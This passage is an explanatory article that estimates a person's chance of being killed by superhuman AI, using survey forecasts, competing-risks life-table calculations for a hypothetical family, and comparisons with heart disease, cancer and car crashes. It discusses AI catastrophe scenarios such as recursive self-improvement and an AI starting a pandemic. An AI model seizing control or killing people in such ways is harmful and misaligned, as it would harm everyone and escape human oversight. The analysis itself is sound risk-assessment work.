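According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, and was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly builds better versions of itself. Nearly all of his 10% estimate therefore depends on AI that did not yet exist. Maxwell also reported that an Anthropic safety review in August had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing its own research as low, though with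 less confidence than before.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views within about two days. Axios found that many people took Hubinger's reply for either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon answered the marketing charge by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks could not make that argument as easily because they still worked at Anthropic.

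The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation, since former employees had made similar claims before. His headline accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators, and the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty. According to Axios, the uproar arose because people inside a laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders heard it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

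### Whether the probabilities are invented

The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger giving any number. He did not mind warnings as such, only made-up probabilities. He argued that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading company will assume it is an expert's estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID, by contrast, could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. Gold also pointed out that Hubinger had left college in 2019 and that expertise in alignment is narrow, whereas the question involves biology, infrastructure, government and how complex systems fail. He endorsed a post by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who called it irresponsible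 for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

Much of this is correct, and some people who give numbers admit it. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People with a firm estimate in mind would not change it that much because of the answer format.

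Gold goes too far in concluding that there is no evidence behind the number. There is none about extinctions, but there is evidence about earlier steps in the argument, such as how fast AI is improving and whether developers can reliably control their current systems. Hubinger's work bears directly on the question of control. He learns much less from it about whether an AI could reach every submarine crew, so a listener would be right to give that part of his estimate no special authority.

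The usual reply to objections like Gold's is that people who refuse to name a probability still have to act on one. Gold calls the risks serious and thinks people may reasonably warn about them, so he presumably thinks the chance is higher than one in a billion. A government that spends nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe is acting as if the danger is tiny or spending wouldn't reduce it.

That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that decisions require a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that does so is acting as if the chance is above 1%, but it doesn't need to know whether the figure is 2% or 40%. The reply also gives no reason to prefer Hubinger's 10% to somebody else's 0.1%. It does support working through several very different probabilities to see which decisions they would change.

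Leaving out the number might not have reduced the public alarm much. The post that 150 million people saw was Coxon's, and it contained no probability.

### Who chooses to study the risk

People rarely devote a career to a danger they think is imaginary, so AI safety researchers will give high estimates of the risk in a poll even if it is small. People who have never thought about the subject might underestimate a large risk.

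Self-selection can have a big effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard almost the same extinction question that the AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper gives self-selection as a likely part of the explanation, along with slightly different wording, a different way of recording answers and more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

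Selection bias was less of a problem for Grace and colleagues because they invited people who had published at AI conferences, regardless of their views on the danger. Those who were worried may still have been more likely to respond. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe steps to limit and measure that bias.

Superforecasters qualify through their record on world events, which avoids one selection effect but may introduce another. In most years, most countries see no dramatic change, so a good record may favor people who expect little change. That expectation helps in forecasting elections, but it would explain why superforecasters have done worst on AI, where dramatic changes have kept happening.

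Selection also doesn't show whether a worried group is wrong. Epoch AI, a research organization, looked at a group of forecasters. Three-quarters of them gave over a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests of AI research ability turned out about right. This is some reason to take their timelines seriously, but much weaker evidence about their risk estimates, since a person can predict benchmarks well and still be wrong about what a superhuman AI would do.

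A sensible response is to start with estimates from groups chosen for reasons unrelated to worry about AI, and to use safety researchers' estimates for the scenario in which those researchers are right. Discarding the researchers' estimates would also exclude most of the people who have examined the arguments closely.

### Matching a risk to a date

"Within a decade", "by 2100" and "given arrival" are three different quantities, and a calculation that mixes them will be wrong. If AI kills people soon after it becomes superhuman, the connection is roughly

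chance of being killed by a date = chance of arrival by that date × *d*

So to get *d* from a forecast "by" some date, we divide it by the same forecaster's chance of arrival by that date. Hubinger's figure is over 10% within a decade. His *d* is over 11% if he thinks superhuman AI has a 90% chance of arriving in that time, and over 20% if he thinks the chance is 50%. His post didn't include a timeline, so we can't tell from it which figure is right.

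Filling the gap with someone else's timeline can give a misleading result. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Dividing Hubinger's 10% by that chance gives a *d* of over 50%, but this combines a worried person's risk estimate with an unworried group's dates, and neither Hubinger nor the experts made such a claim.

The opposite mistake is to treat Hubinger's 10% as *d* and multiply it by the chance of arrival. If that chance is 50%, the result is 5%, which is half what it should be because the calculation counts the uncertainty about arrival twice.

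The panel's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and about a 40% chance of AGI by then. Dividing 2% by 40% gives 5%, which matches their direct answer for 2050 with rapid progress. The match is partly luck, since the two surveys used different definitions of AI and some catastrophes could come before AGI, but it suggests that the answers are not wildly inconsistent. Allowing for survivors, this suggests a *d* between 0.5% and 5%.

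Another problem with forecasts "by 2100" is that they cover more time than most people have left. On average, the grandparent in the example family will live until about 2042, the parent until about 2072 and the child until about 2101. A forecast for 2100 is therefore close to a lifetime estimate for the child, but it includes decades after the grandparent is likely to have died.

One also cannot divide a long forecast into equal yearly risks. The AI models gave a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which would be about 0.25% a year if the risk were even. For the next 12 months they gave 0.01%, which is 25 times lower. Most of the forecast risk evidently comes later, once AI is more capable, so the calculation handles arrival and danger separately.

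### Where the low, middle and high inputs fall

Counting from the end of 2026, the three illustrative timelines can be set beside two of the published ones.

| Chance of arrival | Before 2028 | By 2039 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| Middle inputs | 7% | 59% | 81% |
| High inputs | 22% | 95% | over 99% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AGI | | 20% | 40% |
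| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | | |

The low timeline is close to the expert panel's. Superhuman AI is harder to build than the panel's AGI, so the low timeline may fairly reflect when those experts expect superhuman AI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task, which falls between the low and middle timelines.

Sentinel's date and the AI Futures Project's numbers are both earlier than the high timeline's median, so "high" is not an upper limit. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a 35–65% chance before 2028 would put the median about nine to 21 months away, instead of the high timeline's three years.

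For *d*, the low value of 1% fits the panel's 5% estimate for rapid progress if the catastrophes kill a fifth of humanity on average. The middle value of 5% fits the same estimate if they kill nearly everyone. It also matches the researchers' 2023 median, but that figure includes disempowerment, so the chance of death alone would be lower. The high value of 25% is above Hinton's range and consistent with Hubinger's minimum, but far below Yampolskiy's estimate and the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

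The inputs combine early arrival with high danger, and the panel's answers give some support for this. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But part of the difference arises because AI is still just an assistant in 2030 in the slow scenario, so superhuman AI has fewer years to arrive and do harm before 2050. The fivefold increase therefore overstates how much *d* itself depends on the arrival date.

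## Calculating one person's chance of being killed by AI

AI can kill someone in 2050 only if nothing else has killed them first. The calculation therefore goes through the future one year at a time. For each year, it multiplies the chance that the person has survived ordinary causes until then by the chance that superhuman AI arrives that year, and then by *d*:

chance that AI kills the person in year *t* = *S*(*t*) × *a*(*t*) × *d*

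The life table gives *S*(*t*), the chance of surviving ordinary causes until the start of year *t*. The timeline gives *a*(*t*), the chance that superhuman AI first arrives in year *t*. If the yearly chance of arrival is a constant *h*, then *a*(*t*) = *h*(1 − *h*)ᵗ⁻¹, because superhuman AI must not have arrived in any of the *t* − 1 earlier years.

Adding the results for ten years gives the chance that AI kills the person within ten years. These results can be added, unlike values of *h*, because each one already accounts for the possibility of earlier arrival and a person can die only once.

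Ordinary death needs a matching formula. If *q*(*t*) is the life table's chance of dying during year *t* for someone alive at its start, and *A*(*t*) is the chance that superhuman AI has arrived by the end of that year, then

chance that something else kills the person in year *t* = *S*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) × (1 − *d* × *A*(*t*))

The last factor is the chance that AI has not already killed the person. Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for causes of death like these, where dying of one rules out dying of the others. Within each year, both formulas apply the risk from AI before the other risks. This order is arbitrary but makes almost no difference.

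### The parent's first ten years

For the 35-year-old parent under the middle inputs, *h* is 6.7% and *d* is 5%. In the second year, the steps are:

1. In the table by Arias and colleagues, 97,167 of the 97,329 people alive at 35 reach 36, so *S* is 99.83%.
2. There is a 93.3% chance that AI did not arrive in the first year. Multiplying that by 6.7% gives a 6.25% chance that it arrives in the second.
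3. The chance that AI kills the parent that year is 99.83% × 6.25% × 5%, or 0.312%.

| Year | Survives ordinary causes until then | AI arrives that year | AI kills the parent | Something else kills the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.70% | 0.335% | 0.166% |
| 2 | 99.83% | 6.25% | 0.312% | 0.174% |
| 3 | 99.66% | 5.83% | 0.290% | 0.183% |
| 4 | 99.47% | 5.44% | 0.271% | 0.192% |
| 5 | 99.28% | 5.08% | 0.252% | 0.202% |
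| All ten years | | 50% | 2.48% | 2.09% |

The chance of death from AI falls each year, mainly because superhuman AI is more likely to have already arrived, while the chance of ordinary death rises as the parent ages.

The parent has a 95.43% chance of surviving all ten years. Adding the two totals in the bottom row brings this to 100%. A sum above 100% would mean the calculation had counted somebody's death twice.

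Competing risks hardly matter in this example. Ignoring ordinary deaths would raise the parent's calculated chance of being killed by AI from 2.48% to 2.50%, and ignoring AI would raise the calculated chance of ordinary death from 2.09% to 2.12%.

### Results for the family

The same procedure gives each family member's chance of being killed by AI. The life table doesn't give separate yearly figures from age 100 on, but too few people live past 100 for this to affect the results.

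| | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, within 10 years | 0.16% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Child, within 30 years | 0.40% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Child, lifetime | 0.72% | 4.9% | 25.0% |
| Parent, within 10 years | 0.16% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Parent, within 30 years | 0.39% | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| Parent, lifetime | 0.54% | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Grandparent, within 10 years | 0.14% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
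| Grandparent, within 30 years | 0.24% | 3.2% | 22.7% |
| Grandparent, lifetime | 0.24% | 3.2% | 22.7% |

Since *d* is the same every year, a person's lifetime risk is *d* multiplied by the chance of living to see superhuman AI. Under the middle inputs, the child has a 99% chance of living that long, the parent 93% and the grandparent 63%. Under the low inputs, those chances are 72%, 54% and 24%. Anyone who accepts a timeline but prefers another value of *d* can multiply that value by these percentages.

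Age affects the risk most when superhuman AI is likely to arrive late. Under the low inputs, the child's lifetime risk is three times the grandparent's, because the grandparent will probably die before superhuman AI exists. Under the high inputs, superhuman AI will probably exist within a few years, so the grandparent's risk is nearly as high as the child's.

With the low inputs, most of the child's risk also falls more than ten years from now, whereas with the high inputs about nine tenths of it falls in the next ten years. An estimate that covers only a short period therefore understates the danger for someone who expects late arrival.

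The adjustment to ordinary deaths is largest for the grandparent under the high inputs. The life table gives a 70-year-old a 24.4% chance of dying within ten years. The formula lowers the chance of an ordinary death to 20.2%, because AI sometimes kills the grandparent first. For example, AI might kill a grandparent at 73 who would otherwise have died of a heart attack at 78.

### Using a timeline without a constant yearly chance

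The formulas work with any timeline that one can turn into a chance for each year. Most forecasts give only a few dates, so one has to estimate the chances for the years in between. The simplest method is to spread the chance between two dates evenly across those years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for example, gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, an increase of 20 percentage points over 11 years, or about 1.8 points a year. The same survey implies about 60% by 2065 and gives 80% by 2100. Using those yearly chances in the first formula gives the parent about a 61% chance of living to see AGI. If *d* were 1%, the parent's lifetime risk would be about 0.6%, close to the 0.54% in the table.

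It is important to subtract the earlier figure. Using 40% for the period from 2040 to 2050 would count the first 20% twice.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat the date superhuman AI arrives as unrelated to the person's ordinary risk of death, which cannot be quite true. A nuclear war would kill many people and would probably also delay AI. Nearly superhuman AI might speed up medical research, which would improve the grandparent's chance of living until superhuman AI arrives. But these connections can't change the ten-year results by much. Even if nothing else could kill the grandparent, the ten-year risk from AI under the middle inputs would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

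The formulas also assume that if AI kills someone, it does so in the year it arrives. If any deaths instead came five years later, the parent's ten-year risk under the middle inputs would fall from 2.5% to 1.4%, because AI arriving in the second half of the decade would not kill anyone until after the decade ended. The grandparent's lifetime risk would fall from 3.2% to 2.5%. The child's lifetime risk would stay at about 4.9%, since the child is likely to live through the extra five years.

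The calculation assumes that people who survive AI's arrival die of other causes at the same rates as before. This is perhaps the least realistic assumption, because an AI that outperforms the best medical researchers would probably change how long people live. But it affects only the second formula. If AI kills people when it arrives or not at all, cures discovered later can't change anyone's chance of being killed by it.

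The calculation also uses the same *d* no matter when AI arrives. Someone who thinks early arrival is more dangerous can use a higher *d* for the earlier years without otherwise changing the first formula.

Finally, the life table describes an average American in 2024. At 70, the chance of dying within ten years is 28% for a man and 21% for a woman, so a particular grandparent's ordinary risk could differ a lot from the average. The table also covers only the kinds of death that happened that year. If there is a real chance of a nuclear war or a much worse pandemic, its ordinary risks are too low.

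### The 2022 post

The best-known calculation is in the pseudonymous post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2022). Its example was a 23-year-old man in the UK, and it counted death within 30 years as dying young. It used Ajeya Cotra's spreadsheet for the chance of AGI in each year, Carlsmith's report for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives (7.9%), and UK actuarial tables for the chance of dying from any other cause.

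The method was:

1. Add up the yearly chances of arrival through 2052. The result in the next step implies a total of about 47%.
2. Multiply that total by 7.9%. This gives a 3.7% chance that AI kills him.
3. Find his chance of dying from anything else over the same period. The tables gave 5.3%, which the post called natural causes, although it includes accidents.
4. Divide 3.7% by the sum of 3.7% and 5.3%. The result is 41%.

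AI accounts for 41% of his risk of dying early. Reading that figure as his chance of being killed by AI would overstate the chance by a factor of eleven.

The post could support its title without breaking down ordinary deaths by cause. It notes that no single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so AI would be the most likely cause of an early death even if it killed somewhat fewer people than all other causes combined. Critics immediately questioned whether early deaths should be singled out.

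AI's share of early deaths depends heavily on a person's ordinary risk of dying. The American tables from Arias and colleagues give a man of 23 an 8.0% chance of dying within 30 years and a woman of 23 a 4.3% chance. With the same 3.7% for AI, its share would be 32% for the man and 46% for the woman. The man's share is lower only because he is more likely to die of something else.

### The correction for competing risks

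A commenter called nostalgebraist found a mistake in the post's spreadsheet. It accounted for the possibility that the man had already died in an earlier year when calculating his chance of natural death, but not his chance of death from AI. If AGI arrived in 2050, the spreadsheet gave him a 7.9% chance of dying from it even in cases where a car had killed him in 2035. The mistake is equivalent to leaving *S*(*t*) out of the formula above.

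After correcting the spreadsheet, nostalgebraist reported that AI's share of early deaths went down a bit but was not dramatically different. The change is small because only about 5.3% of men like him die of something else by 2052. Even if AI could kill him only in the final year, the correction would lower his risk from AI by roughly a twentieth at most, from 3.7% to 3.5%. AI's share of early deaths would then be 40% instead of 41%.

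Strictly speaking, the man's chance of a natural death also needs adjusting, since AI might kill him first. This lowers it from 5.3% to no less than 5.1%, which raises AI's share slightly again.

The post's author replied that the yearly chances came directly from Cotra's spreadsheet and that the numbers were too small for the correction to make much difference. The first point doesn't answer the objection, because Cotra's figures cover only when AI arrives, not whether a particular man is still alive. The second is right for a man of 23 but would be wrong for an old person. Under the middle inputs, leaving out *S*(*t*) would raise the grandparent's calculated 30-year risk from the correct 3.2% to 4.4%.

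The mistake also becomes obvious over a long enough period. According to the post, the chance of natural death eventually approaches 100% while the chance of death from AI approaches 7.9%. Those add up to 107.9%, but a person can die only once. Over a whole lifetime, each percentage point of risk from AI must lower the chance of dying from something else by one point.

### Which of the post's inputs are out of date

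The timeline is the most outdated part of the post's estimate. Cotra's original forecast had a median of 2052 for transformative AI and, according to the article *Biological Anchors*, an almost 80% chance of it by 2100. A month after the post appeared, Cotra moved the median ten years earlier, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and raised the chance by 2050 to about 60%. The higher chance by 2050 would alone increase the post's 3.7% to at least 4.7%, and AI's share of early deaths to about 47%.

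By February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that a timeline centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and put most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. That range fairly describes the views of people who follow AI closely, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gives later dates for AGI than Cotra originally gave for transformative AI. The old timeline no longer reflects Cotra's views, though someone who trusts the panel would get a similar answer by using it.

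The 7.9% was out of date before the post appeared, because Carlsmith had already raised his overall estimate to over 10%. Expecting the AI sooner could explain at most part of the increase, because his other five probabilities would give only 7.9% even if its arrival by 2070 were certain. So he must also have come to think that such AI was more dangerous, with a chance of catastrophe above 10% if it arrives, or above 15% if his 65% for arrival had not changed.

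Combining the two revisions gives at least a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050 (60% × 10%), and over 9% with the higher figure. Either would exceed the young man's 5.3% chance of dying from everything else. But this comparison repeats the post's most serious error, treating existential catastrophe as death.

The post also presented the 7.9% as more precise than it was. When Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises instead of six, the chance of catastrophe given such AI came to 35% × 20%, or 7%. With the six premises, his overall result ranged from about 1% using low-end estimates to about 40% using high-end ones.

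The post also assumed that the catastrophe would come in the same year as AGI, whereas Carlsmith's 7.9% is the chance of a catastrophe at any time up to 2070. If AGI arrived in 2045 and the catastrophe in 2065, the post would count the man as killed before 53, although he would have been 66.

The actuarial tables have changed least. The man is now about 27, and his chance of dying in the next 30 years is somewhat higher than it was at 23. The author expected death rates to fall as medicine improves, which would make the 5.3% too high.

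The author thought the inputs were too low even in 2022. The author's own guesses were a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and a median arrival date of 2040. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, these guesses imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe by 2052, more than three times the risk from everything else. The author also warned that self-selection might have made the published numbers far too high.

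### One event for the whole family

Under the middle inputs, the child and the parent each have a 2.5% chance of being killed by AI within ten years, and the grandparent has a 2.3% chance. If the catastrophe kills everyone, one event accounts for all three deaths, so the chance that AI kills at least one of them is about 2.5%, not the 7.3% obtained by adding the three figures. The chance that it kills all three is about 2.3%.

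If these were three unrelated risks of the same size, the family would have about a 7.1% chance of losing at least one member, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of losing all three.

Most ordinary deaths are much closer to the unrelated case. According to the life table, the child has a 0.14% chance of dying over the next ten years and the parent has a 2.1% chance. Adding these gives nearly the correct chance that at least one of them dies, because a fatal illness in one rarely coincides with a fatal illness in the other. The parent's own risk and the risk of losing the child are therefore separate reasons to worry. Extinction would kill both, so the parent's risk already includes the child's, and the parent does not face an additional 2.5% chance of outliving the child.

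Adding the three figures gives 0.073, which is the expected number of deaths in the family rather than a probability of death. In most outcomes AI kills none of them, and in nearly all the rest it kills all three.

Over a lifetime the family's risks separate somewhat, because the older members may die before AI arrives. The child's lifetime risk under the middle inputs is 4.9%. It consists of about:

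- 3.1% in which AI kills all three.
- 1.5% in which it kills the child and the parent, after the grandparent has died of something else.
- 0.3% in which the parent has also died already.

By then the child may be middle-aged, with children who would share the same risk.

The calculation for the family changes if the catastrophe leaves survivors. A *d* of 5% could mean a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 10% chance that half of all people die. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the family's prospects are very different. The figures below assume that all three family members are alive when AI arrives and that the half who die are chosen at random.

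| | 5% chance that everyone dies | 10% chance that half of people die |
|---|---|---|
| The parent dies | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of the three dies | 5% | 8.75% |
| All three die | 5% | 1.25% |
| The child dies and the parent survives | 0% | 2.5% |

A parent who fears outliving a child more than dying together would therefore find the second case worse, even though *d* is the same. Deaths in a real disaster would not be random, because people who live together catch the same infections and are near the same explosions. If half of humanity died, a family would be more likely to live or die together than the right-hand column suggests.

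## Comparing that chance with ordinary causes of death

A 2.5% chance that AI kills a given person within ten years is hard to judge on its own. Most people have some sense of how dangerous driving or heart disease is, so writers on catastrophic risk often use those for comparison. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, and a foundation and a politician have both claimed too much in ones they published.

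### Rules for a fair comparison

- Use the same person. Road crashes give the average American about a 0.12% chance of dying over ten years, but for a child of 5 the chance is only about 0.02%.
- Use the same period. A chance over a century is not comparable with a chance over a year or a lifetime.
- Use the same kind of figure. The death risk given arrival, *d*, assumes that superhuman AI arrives, whereas the chance of dying of cancer assumes nothing. A share of deaths, such as the 41% in the 2022 post, is different again.
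- Compare single causes with single causes.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, because nobody has settled what counts as a single cause. Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025), in *Deaths*, describe the official American procedure and admit that ranking causes is partly subjective. Statisticians choose 52 causes from a longer list and rank them by number of deaths. The causes must not overlap, so a ranking that includes cancer cannot also include lung cancer. Road crashes have no official rank because they belong to the larger category of accidents. Ranked separately, lung cancer would have come sixth in 2023 and road crashes 13th.

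Someone who wanted AI to rank higher could split cancer into lung, breast and colon cancer but keep AI as a single cause. The choice of age group also affects the ranking. In 2023, cancer was the second most common cause of death for men aged 45–49 but the third for men aged 45–54, and a 45-year-old man belongs to both groups.

Official statistics also assign each death to one underlying cause. If AI started a pandemic, the death certificates would presumably record an infection. A comparison has to count those deaths under AI or under infectious disease, but not both.

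### Where AI would rank for the family

The table below uses final figures for 2024. Deaths by cause come from two charts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* and *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives total deaths and death rates by age, which can be used to calculate the number of people in each age group.

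For example, heart disease killed 11,607 of about 45.5 million Americans aged 35–44 in one year. That is 25 in 100,000, or about 0.25% over ten years. The suicide rates are from the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), and the totals for all causes are from the life table by Arias and colleagues.

| Chance of dying within ten years | Child, 5 | Parent, 35 | Grandparent, 70 |
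|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.004% | 0.25% | about 5–6% |
| Cancer | 0.021% | 0.25% | about 5–6% |
| Road crashes | 0.018% | 0.14% | about 0.13% |
| Suicide | 0.012% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| All ordinary causes | 0.14% | 2.1% | 24% |
| AI, low inputs | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| AI, middle inputs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| AI, high inputs | 22.5% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Some of the grandparent's figures are rougher because the CDC charts put everyone over 65 in one group. Heart disease and cancer together caused 44% of deaths in that group, and 44% of the grandparent's 24% is nearly 11%. Cancer probably accounts for slightly more than half of that, since USAFacts' *What are the top causes of death for people 65 and older?* reports that cancer is the leading cause of death from 65 to 79 and heart disease is from 80 on. The road-crash figure uses the average rate for everyone over 65. According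 to the National Safety Council's *Age Group Comparisons*, the rate is highest from 75 on, so the average should be about right for someone in their seventies.

For the child, AI ranks first with all three sets of inputs. Accidents are the leading ordinary cause, at about 0.04%. With the low inputs, the risk from AI is four times that, and slightly higher than the risk from all ordinary causes combined. With the middle inputs, it is about 17 times that combined risk.

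With the low inputs, AI is the parent's fifth most likely cause of death, after accidents (0.64%), heart disease, cancer and suicide, and just ahead of liver disease (0.11%). Accidental poisoning alone, mostly drug overdoses, is more than twice as likely as AI to kill the parent. With the middle inputs, AI is slightly more likely to kill the parent than all other causes combined. With the high inputs, it is about ten times as likely as all other causes combined.

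For the grandparent, the low inputs put AI well outside the top ten, at about the level of suicide. Influenza and pneumonia, the tenth most common cause of death for people over 65, would give the grandparent a risk of around 0.4%. With the middle inputs, AI comes third at about 1.5%, behind cancer and heart disease and ahead of stroke. With the high inputs, AI comes first and is nearly as likely to kill the grandparent as all the other causes combined.

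AI ranks first for the child because so few American children die of anything, and not because it is a special danger to children.

The child's result also holds with expert forecasts instead of illustrative inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which gives the average person between a 0.03% and a 0.3% chance of dying in one. A 5-year-old has about a 0.02% chance of dying in an accident over the same period, so AI would still come first, though perhaps not by much. The parent's chance of dying in an accident by then is about 0.3%, which AI would match only if the catastrophe killed nearly everyone.

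### How the period changes the result

AI's share of a person's risk is the chance that AI kills them divided by the chance that they die of anything, including AI. With the middle inputs, it looks like this:

| AI's share of the risk of death | One year | Ten years | Thirty years | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 96% | 95% | 69% | 4.9% |
| Parent | 67% | 54% | 25% | 4.6% |
| Grandparent | 16% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |

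A writer can therefore truthfully say that AI makes up 96% of the child's risk of death or 4.9% of it, depending on the period covered. Everyone dies eventually, so AI's share of the lifetime risk is the chance that AI kills them, which can't be more than *d*. Over a short period a young person will probably not die, so even a modest risk from AI can make up most of the total. Ordinary causes overtake AI only when the child is about 48, more than four decades from now, compared with about 13 years from now for the parent.

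Xu and colleagues report that heart disease caused 22.2% of American deaths in 2024, cancer 20.2%, accidents 6.4%, stroke 5.4% and chronic lung disease 4.7%. These percentages roughly approximate a newborn's lifetime chance of dying from each cause. At 4.9%, AI would rank fifth over the child's lifetime, just behind stroke, although it ranked first by a wide margin over ten years. With the low inputs, the child's lifetime risk from AI would be 0.72%, less than half the 1.6% for suicide, the tenth cause. With the high inputs, AI would still rank first.

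Choosing a short period can also make AI look like a smaller risk. The one-year column depends on the simplifying assumption that the chance of arrival is the same every year. Someone who expects nothing dangerous for a decade would get a one-year share close to zero. The four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, that is lower than the child's 0.015% chance of dying from everything else.

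The right period depends on the question being asked. Ten years suits a family deciding which dangers to act on now, while someone wondering what they will eventually die of needs a lifetime comparison. A comparison that uses only one period deserves suspicion, particularly if it is very short, as in a 2026 claim that AI accounts for about 95% of one man's risk of dying within two years.

### Whether the cause of an early death matters

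The 2022 post compared AI only with other causes of death within 30 years. Its author, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, admitted that this restriction made AI's share much larger. The commenter nostalgebraist thought the restriction made the statistic useless as a reason for concern.

Even if the post's assumptions are right, nostalgebraist argued, the young man probably won't die young. If he does, the cause will probably be something that kills young people. Looking only at early deaths therefore makes AI and bus accidents seem important and Alzheimer's disease seem negligible, but that is no reason to worry more about buses and less about Alzheimer's. The calculation would suit someone who valued every year of life until 2052 equally and later years not at all, but hardly anyone has those preferences.

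The author agreed that the numbers don't give one person a selfish reason to work on AI safety, mainly because one person can change the risk so little. But the author defended giving early deaths more weight, because someone who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while a young person who avoids being hit by a bus may live another 60 years. The author expected the risk from AI to reduce a young person's life expectancy noticeably, but had not calculated by how much.

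The parent's figures support that reply. With the middle inputs, the parent has a 4.6% lifetime chance of dying because of AI. Alzheimer's caused 3.8% of American deaths in 2024, so the two are about equally likely. But if AI does kill the parent, it will probably be within the next 20 years, when the parent would otherwise have had decades left. Allowing for when superhuman AI might arrive, the risk reduces the parent's life expectancy by about 1.6 years. A person who dies at 80 loses an average of 9.4 years, so a 3.8% chance of dying of Alzheimer's at that age reduces life expectancy by less than 0.4 years. The reduction from AI is therefore more than four times as large.

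The 41% is still a poor measure of how much to worry, as nostalgebraist said. If the young man's risks were a thousand times smaller, 0.0037% from AI and 0.0053% from everything else, AI's share would still be 41% and he could reasonably ignore both. The 30-year limit is also arbitrary, since it counts a death at 52 in full and a death at 54 not at all. A person who cares about all the years ahead does have good reason to worry more about being killed by a bus than about an equally likely death from Alzheimer's, but multiplying each cause's probability by the years it would take away accounts for this without a cutoff.

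### The 2016 comparison with car crashes

In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, which studies threats to humanity, claimed that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), published in Fortune, reported the figures behind this claim. An American's chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The estimated chance of human extinction was 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century.

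Fortune converted 1 in 120 to 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%. Comparing that lifetime risk with 9.5% also mismatches the periods, because the 9.5% covers a century, which is longer than most lives. Extinction comes out about nine times as likely as a fatal crash over one year, and about 11 times as likely over the mismatched periods. Neither ratio is five, but both make extinction the more likely of the two, so fixing the arithmetic would not have changed the headline much.

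The larger problem is that the 0.1% comes from an assumption in the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the review, had to decide how much weight to give to people in the distant future. He did not think their welfare matters less merely because they are born later, but he allowed for the chance that humanity will die out before they can be born. He assumed this chance was 0.1% a year, so a benefit a century from now gets about 90.5% of the weight of the same benefit today.

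So the 0.1% was an assumption Stern made to set a discount rate, not an estimate based on studying how likely asteroids, wars or pandemics were to kill everyone. A rough figure was good enough for that purpose, because 0.1% and 0.01% both mean that future people count for nearly as much as present ones. But the comparison with car crashes depends on which figure is used. At 0.01% a year, extinction would have been slightly less likely than a car crash to kill an American.

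### The 2021 comparison with car crashes and murder

Andrew Leigh, an Australian member of parliament, made a similar comparison in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*. According to the publisher's description, a typical American has a 1 in 6 chance of dying in a catastrophe such as nuclear war, bioterrorism or out-of-control AI, which is 15 times the chance of dying in a car crash and 31 times the chance of being murdered.

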